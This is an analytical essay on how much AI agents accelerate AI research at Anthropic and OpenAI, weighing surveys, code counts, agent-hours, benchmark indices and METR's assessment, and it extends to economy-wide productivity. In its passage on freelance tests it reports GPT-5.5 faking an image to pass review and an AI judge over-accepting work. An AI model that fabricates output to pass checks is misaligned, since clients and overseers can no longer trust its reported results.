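Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic then contacted five people, four who had given other answers to the key question and one who had not answered it, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it thinks people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey. The later poll was much larger, at 130 people, but METR's doubt about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work applies to it too.

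Even an accurate answer of "four times" could mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes four of them. The first is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and the second is the share of the work that AI does. The third is parallel labour acceleration, the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff to make up for losing AI. The fourth, which Greenblatt prefers, is serial labour acceleration, the factor by which every employee would have to speed up at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for the same loss.

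The increase in output can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by the time the work would take without AI or by the value of the work. Suppose a researcher works as before for 30 hours of a 40-hour week and spends the other 10 supervising agents, whose output would take 130 hours to produce by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take 160 hours, four times as long. But if the agents mostly did clean-up and built side tools, and an hour of that work done by hand is worth a fifth as much as an hour of the researcher's usual work, their output is worth 26 of the researcher's usual hours. The week's work is then worth 56 hours, or 1.4 times as much as before.

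Anthropic gives a real example of such work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. The March poll asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. This restriction was meant to exclude such gains, though respondents may not have followed it.

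Greenblatt thinks a fourfold serial acceleration is very unlikely, because it would imply much faster AI progress than he believes was happening. He assumes that progress on algorithms is proportional to

(serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With the same compute, four times as much labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He roughly guessed a serial acceleration of 1.55 for Mythos Preview, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by only about 18%.

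The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold acceleration of labour would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's conversion falls far outside that range. The company said that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough, and a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic used a very different model, or its "four times" did not mean serial acceleration.

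Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic employees' informal estimates had risen to a gain of about 12 times from newer internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, calculates that a sustained doubling of AI progress would require about a tenfold uplift in labour, because research also needs compute and faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She finds the match with the staff's reports striking but calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

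### From lines of code to research

Kwa tries to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. For M = 8 and β = 50%, the factor is 2.83. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding, that a line of code is as useful as before, and that researchers divide their time to maximize research output.

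The answer barely changes with the elasticity:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code means that agents have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend much more time on it, and a smaller speed-up explains the same rise in code. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or 7.4, so the result is partly a coincidence. Kwa also rules out elasticities below about 0.5, because he doubts that Anthropic's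 staff spend less than 17% of their time coding.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding affects the result much more. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%.

It is also unclear how much each line of code is worth. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as much code when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 and lowers the estimate of research output to between 1.84 and 2.08. If the coding share is also set to 30%, the simple formula gives 1.56, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

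As Kwa points out, wordiness can't explain much of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025 and the newer models don't seem much wordier. It is harder to rule out that the extra code is of little use. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. His method infers the value of coding from the time people choose to spend on it, so if they code more because they enjoy working with agents, the method counts that enjoyment as research value.

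Agents may also help with the rest of the job. If they made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.22 instead of 2.83. Anthropic's session records contain some evidence of such help. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point and asked them for a next step. A Claude grader that knew how each session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore be useful as a second opinion, though the test doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researcher.

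Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR think he infers too much from one number. His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, because even making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make algorithms improve only 1.77 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

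### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent activity per eight-hour human workday, including the hours of subagents that other agents started. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The 3.1 figure measures only running time, though Fortune (2026) presented it as a striking detail of how AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

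An agent that repeats a failed command for an hour adds as much to this total as one that spends the hour finding a serious bug. The total also depends on the harness. If one harness finishes a task with a single agent in an hour, and another uses five subagents for two hours to get the same result, the second adds ten times as many agent-hours. A better harness could lower the total by removing such waste, or raise it by letting agents take on longer work.

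OpenAI had some evidence that staff saved time. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic.

The September report also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI calculated the success rates without the tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true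 rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its main figures, which appear below next to earlier ones:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
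| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Success also varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

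Success rates are a closer measure of research output than running time, but the time saved doesn't rise in proportion to them. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while writing a request for an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much. A harness that halved the time for requests and checks would save another 15 minutes, as much as raising the success rate by 8 percentage points. Where failures are hard to notice, checking takes longer and delegating may save no time.

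OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If that trade left a team equally productive, 60% of the staff with agents would match the full staff without them, a parallel labour acceleration of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Greenblatt argues that multiplying a company's staff by some factor is worth much less than speeding everyone up by the same factor, so the equivalent serial acceleration would be smaller. Even 1.7 is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the questions differed, and people who imagine losing colleagues may assume that the least productive would go first. If they imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, their answers measure only the gain over those older agents.

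In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' research judgement and low-quality output. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had selected, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Counts of code or agent-hours give such insights no extra weight, even though one good idea about training may be worth more than months of routine fixes.

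### More compute and different tasks

The September report says that each OpenAI researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. It adds that available compute had grown significantly. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if their agents had not improved.

The November charts cast doubt on whether agents caused much of that growth. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Kwa infers a large research uplift at Anthropic from the same growth in code. A shortage of compute would explain the pattern, because agents can prepare experiments faster than the chips can run them. But researchers may also have moved to larger experiments,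 or used agents to reject bad ideas before running anything, in which case a flat count could hide real progress.

After a security scare in August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power those models used in one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop and fits the idea that compute is scarce.

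Growth in compute can also speed up research by as much as agents do. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 on its own. The eightfold rise in code, taken at face value, implies a factor of 1.77. The two effects are hard to separate because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for such purchases cuts AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

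Changes in what people delegate can raise success rates even if agents do not improve. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code to serve models. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated work, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, and its September report shows that monitoring was among the uses that had grown noticeably since January. But researchers also tend to hand over harder problems as they come to trust their agents, which lowers the average and hides some of the improvement.

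*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took no human time and Claude gave no help with the rest, staff would get through the same mix of work 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise Claude.

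A laboratory could control for changes in what its researchers delegate by saving a sample of the tasks they delegated in March and giving them to October's agents. Running October's model in March's harness on those tasks would show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

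## Estimates of how much faster AI progress has become

The pace of AI progress has to be measured by how fast new models improve, because counts of code and surveys of staff only describe how AI researchers work. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public part of that estimate is based on a capabilities index.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

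No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out which are harder by comparing the scores of models that took several of them. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C has an expected score, on a benchmark with difficulty D, of

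1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points higher scores 73% and one 20 points higher scores 88%. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Researchers estimate the speed-up by plotting leading models' scores against their dates, fitting one line before a chosen date and another after it, and dividing the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 15 points a year before that date and 29 after, progress became 1.9 times as fast. METR's slopes for Anthropic appear to be close to these. In the LessWrong post series *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates the recent slope at about 29 points a year.

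The ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, and whether it does depends on the formula. Under this formula, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark moves a model almost four times as far up the scale as a rise from 50% to 55%. Small differences in score therefore have a large effect on the slope as models approach the top of the available benchmarks. Epoch AI also says its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, but progress may have sped up gradually.

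Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of 129.9 to 138.7. That 8.8-point range equals about six months of progress at the average rate between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them unreleased models' scores and the dates when most employees got access to those models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not test those models itself.

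The assessment used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the institute, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the public and internal data, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

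| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. That range is a better guide than the interval to what can be concluded from the benchmark scores, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being understated, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

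Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in slope, an explanation that the public models alone would leave open. Adding the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic report, to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the slope instead changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the figure is 1.69. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

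METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 72 of the 90 percentage points of extra speed, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR thinks other factors had a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted. Tadepalli's calculation, which counts the growth in compute for research separately, puts AI's share below half.

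METR, whose staff had seen Anthropic's figures, was confident that training compute did not explain the change. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the steeper slope after that date only if it had started growing faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Mythos Preview used an unusually large amount of compute for its date. In that case, later models should have fallen back towards the old trend, but METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely.

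Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not resolve the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

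### Anthropic's threshold

According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

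The threshold, as Cotra summarises it, has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

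Anthropic's statement does not confirm that progress has already doubled, because an expectation is enough to meet the threshold. METR's baseline also differs from the threshold's. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% above METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold speed-up over METR's baseline would be about 1.6-fold over the threshold's.

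### The case for compounding

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about a tenfold increase in labour. If algorithms account for between half and two thirds of normal progress and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easy ideas.

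Hiring cannot grow much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra expects it to rise faster than that, because better models will speed up researchers further. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require large increases in research labour, because under her formula another doubling would make algorithms improve only 41% faster.

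Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and gives weight to METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this finding covers only the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind the finding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a more cautious view by splitting the feedback into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. The first link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second looks somewhat stronger, because research sped up even though compute was not growing faster. This is evidence against the view that compute already strictly limits research, but it could still do so later.

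On the third link, Davidson points out that some of the recent speed-up may have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should therefore raise their estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces. Davidson became moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research, but still thinks it might not.

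### Other explanations for the steeper slope

A change in training methods could also have produced Anthropic's faster progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) traces the break in the index mostly to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast.

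OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about twofold, at different times. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, and nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training, arriving about a year later, could not explain Anthropic's. This objection is strong because the cause it proposes had an effect of the same size at OpenAI. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR believes that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but a straight line fitted to the whole year cannot show a change in the main cause.

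Evidence from OpenAI could help decide between the two explanations. If coding agents now speed up research greatly, OpenAI's slope should have risen a second time, unless its agents help less than Anthropic's. nostalgebraist describes that slope as roughly constant since the 2024 break. In its November report, OpenAI listed its own index, the "OpenAI ECI", as a measure of output alongside lines of code and experiments. It had warned in its September report that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity.

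Tuning models to benchmarks could also inflate the slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which make up most of AECI. If it did this more after October 2025 than before, the index would show an acceleration that users would not notice. dprkay adds that developers build new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which could push the index towards a straight line whatever the real pace of progress.

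METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Training improves models fastest on such tasks, but much of the value of research lies in choosing which problem to work on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the public models METR tests were becoming harder to measure while quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research.

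### How much of the speed-up comes from harnesses

A better harness can raise a capabilities index directly, by letting an agent solve more benchmark tasks with the same model, or indirectly, by helping researchers work faster and so produce better models. None of these estimates separates the two effects. METR's 80% figure is for AI as a whole, including both the models and the harnesses that Anthropic's staff use.

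A rough calculation suggests a limit on the direct effect of better harnesses. Suppose a better harness raises the score from 50% to 60% on every benchmark in the index. If a is 0.1, this adds 4 points. To explain a rise in the slope from 15 to 29 points a year, harness gains would have to add 14 more points a year than before, which would take three or four extra improvements of that size each year. With flatter benchmarks, where a is 0.05, about two would be enough. Many benchmarks hardly need a harness, and Liu and Han's check, in which a current model did about as well in a year-old version of Claude Code, gives no sign of gains that large. But the check covered only short programming tasks.

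Harnesses would directly affect AECI more than Epoch's index if Anthropic's internal benchmarks include more agentic tasks, where harnesses matter most. Scores in an index may also come from different set-ups. Epoch AI lists better like-for-like comparison of benchmark scores as future work.

The closest thing to a test of the direct effect comes from the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures of progress and found no sign of it in the one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This fits the idea that the acceleration came partly from better use of tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such a restricted setting, which would mean the acceleration came from a change in the models. Both explanations could be true, since models learn to use tools by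 training with them.

The indirect effect builds up over time. If a better harness made Anthropic's researchers 20% more productive, Cotra's assumption about labour and compute implies that algorithms would improve about 10% faster. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 6% faster, which would add just under 2 points a year to the index at the recent rate. Within about two years, these extra points would match the one-time gain of 4 points, as long as researchers kept the advantage and ideas did not start getting harder to find at a faster rate.

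Anthropic could measure the direct effect by running its older models in newer harnesses and its newer models in older ones. Because a speed-up is a ratio of two slopes, it would need models from at least three dates: the start of the baseline, October 2025 and now. Keeping the harness fixed could lower or raise the estimate, as these invented figures show:

| Points gained per year | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 | Speed-up |
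|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in the harness of its time | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Fixed harness, if most harness gains were recent | 14 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Fixed harness, if most harness gains were early | 11 | 26 | 2.4 |

The scenario in the last row is plausible because Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, within METR's baseline period. If moving to a proper agent harness raised scores a lot in that period, the models themselves improved more slowly then than the index suggests, and accelerated more afterward.

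A harness can suit one model and not another, so the choice of fixed harness would affect the result. Running each model in several harnesses, including a plain command line, would show how large this effect is.

These reruns would not measure the indirect effect. If a harness helped researchers build a better model, that model would score higher in every harness, and the whole gain would count as model improvement. To measure this effect, Anthropic would have to give some research teams the current model in an old harness for several months, then compare how much their work improved the next model with how much other teams' work did.

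## Evidence from the wider economy

Most of the work that agents could do lies outside AI laboratories, and a better harness can raise output there even if it does not help improve the next model. It can make an agent cheaper to use for tasks people already give it, or reliable enough to be worth trying on others. Firms can then sell products that used to cost too much to make, such as an animated advertisement for a local business that could not afford an animator. They can also reorganise work. For example, a design agency might give a job that used to need four people to one person who directs agents.

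### From a cheaper task to national productivity

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, gives the usual first approximation:

productivity gain ≈ the affected tasks' share of output × the cost saving

If a better harness cuts costs by 40% on tasks worth 3% of output, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by 1.2%. The economy then spends 1.8% of its resources on these tasks instead of 3%, which frees 1.2% for other uses. This gain happens only once. If firms take four years to adopt the harness, productivity growth is 0.3 percentage points higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate.

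The theorem is exact only when changes are small and prices reflect costs. With a saving as large as 40%, the gain also depends on how much more of the work people buy. The gain is about 1.2% if they buy no more, 1.5% if the work's share of spending stays at 3%, and 2% if that share rises to about 5%.

Running the agent is only part of a task's cost, so the saving from a better harness is easy to overstate. If a task costs $100, with $20 spent on running the agent and $80 on the people who write the request and check the result, a harness that cuts the running cost by 40% saves only 8% of the total. The productivity gain is then 0.24%, not the 1.2% it would be if the 40% cut applied to the whole cost.

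Tasks that have only just become worth delegating also add little at first. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and trying an agent first costs $30, including checking its work. If the agent fails, the person does the task anyway, so delegating saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 30% of the time. A harness that raises the success rate from 25% to 35% makes the task worth delegating, but the average cost falls only from $100 to $95. At a success rate of 75%, it would fall to $55.

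Hulten's formula leaves out new products, because they have no existing share of output to multiply. It also leaves out faster research, which raises output later, and the cost of learning to use the harness.

That last cost can make productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an interview published in Chinese by 冯 (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI but have seen no benefit yet, so their output per hour has fallen. Most have not used AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have gained a lot. If productivity rose 10% at those firms, fell 3% at another 20% of firms and did not change at the rest, the average gain across firms of equal size would be only 0.4%.

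### Tests built from paid work

To apply the formula, economists need to know which tasks agents can finish and at what cost. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design, mostly from workers on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

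In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Harnesses changed over that period as well as models. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety describes the set-up it used for an earlier round of tests, in which Fable 5 had the highest score, 15.8%. The agents ran in Claude Code or Codex and had up to 24 hours per project. The Center added a tool that let them control a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center says this loop improved results but does not say by how much.

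In Claude Cowork, another Anthropic harness, Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% in the new set-up, or about ten more projects. Opus 4.6 would have to be run in the new set-up too to show how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the harness. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 comes more from the model, because both ran in the same harness, although Fable 5 had three times the budget to cover its higher price per token.

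*PolyWorkBench* did test the same model in different harnesses on office work, and Opus 4.8 scored much higher in Claude Code than in Codex. But the scores came from a checklist, and a client may reject work that meets most of a checklist. Epoch AI found such a gap between scores and acceptable work when it tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

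Running costs can also cancel much of the benefit. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on each project, which gives an upper limit on the cost per accepted result before anyone pays for checking:

| Model | Spending cap per project | Projects accepted | Cost per accepted project if every run reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |

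Most runs stopped below the cap, so the real costs were lower. The limits are still close to or above $633, the average cost of a project done by a professional. At Fable 5.2's success rate, a $150 cap would give a limit of about $360. A harness that raises the success rate without using more tokens therefore matters more for output here than one that achieves extra successes through longer runs.

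Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of the saving, "autoflation", which is close to Hulten's calculation for a fixed set of projects. It is the percentage by which the total cost falls if each project goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can complete it:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cost of the cheapest successful agent) ÷ Σ human cost

The measure assumes that the client knows in advance which projects the agent will complete. Suppose a professional charges $200 for each of 100 projects, and an agent can complete 40 of them at $50 per attempt. Autoflation is then 30%. If the client has to try the agent on all 100 projects and pay a professional for the 60 it fails, the saving falls to 15%. If checking each attempt costs another $30, there is no saving.

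Checking agents' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its acceptance rate matched that of human judges. On GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but an automated harness search that relied on it could select harnesses that produce more convincing fakes instead of better work.

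The 41.3% success rate covers projects from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so it is not an estimate of the share of remote work that agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, which probably makes the test easier than a real job, but they also left out back-end programming, which suits agents well. Success rates on the index do not fall as projects get longer, so the length of work can't be used to estimate how much of it agents can do either. Agents fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, and a harness that keeps them working for longer will not help them hear the melody. Yet a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

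Models do better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from a wide range of professions. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as already near human parity on its tasks in October 2025, when the same generation of agents was failing almost every freelance project. They attribute the difference to GDPval's focus on work that many professions share, such as writing and web searches, whereas a freelance project runs from the brief to the finished product.

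Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and that many tasks are not worth the price of a top model. GDPx, their own test, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. That choice is sensible for tracking the best models, but GDPval's approach is closer to what Hulten's formula requires for estimating national output, since a large gain in a very small field adds little. The point about price also suggests that, outside those few fields, harnesses could matter most by letting cheap models do routine work reliably, which would make more of that work worth delegating.

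Some evidence from the freelance market suggests that firms are reorganising work and not only buying it more cheaply. OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, finds that clients are combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI, so the study does not show that AI made projects larger.

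### Productivity and GDP statistics

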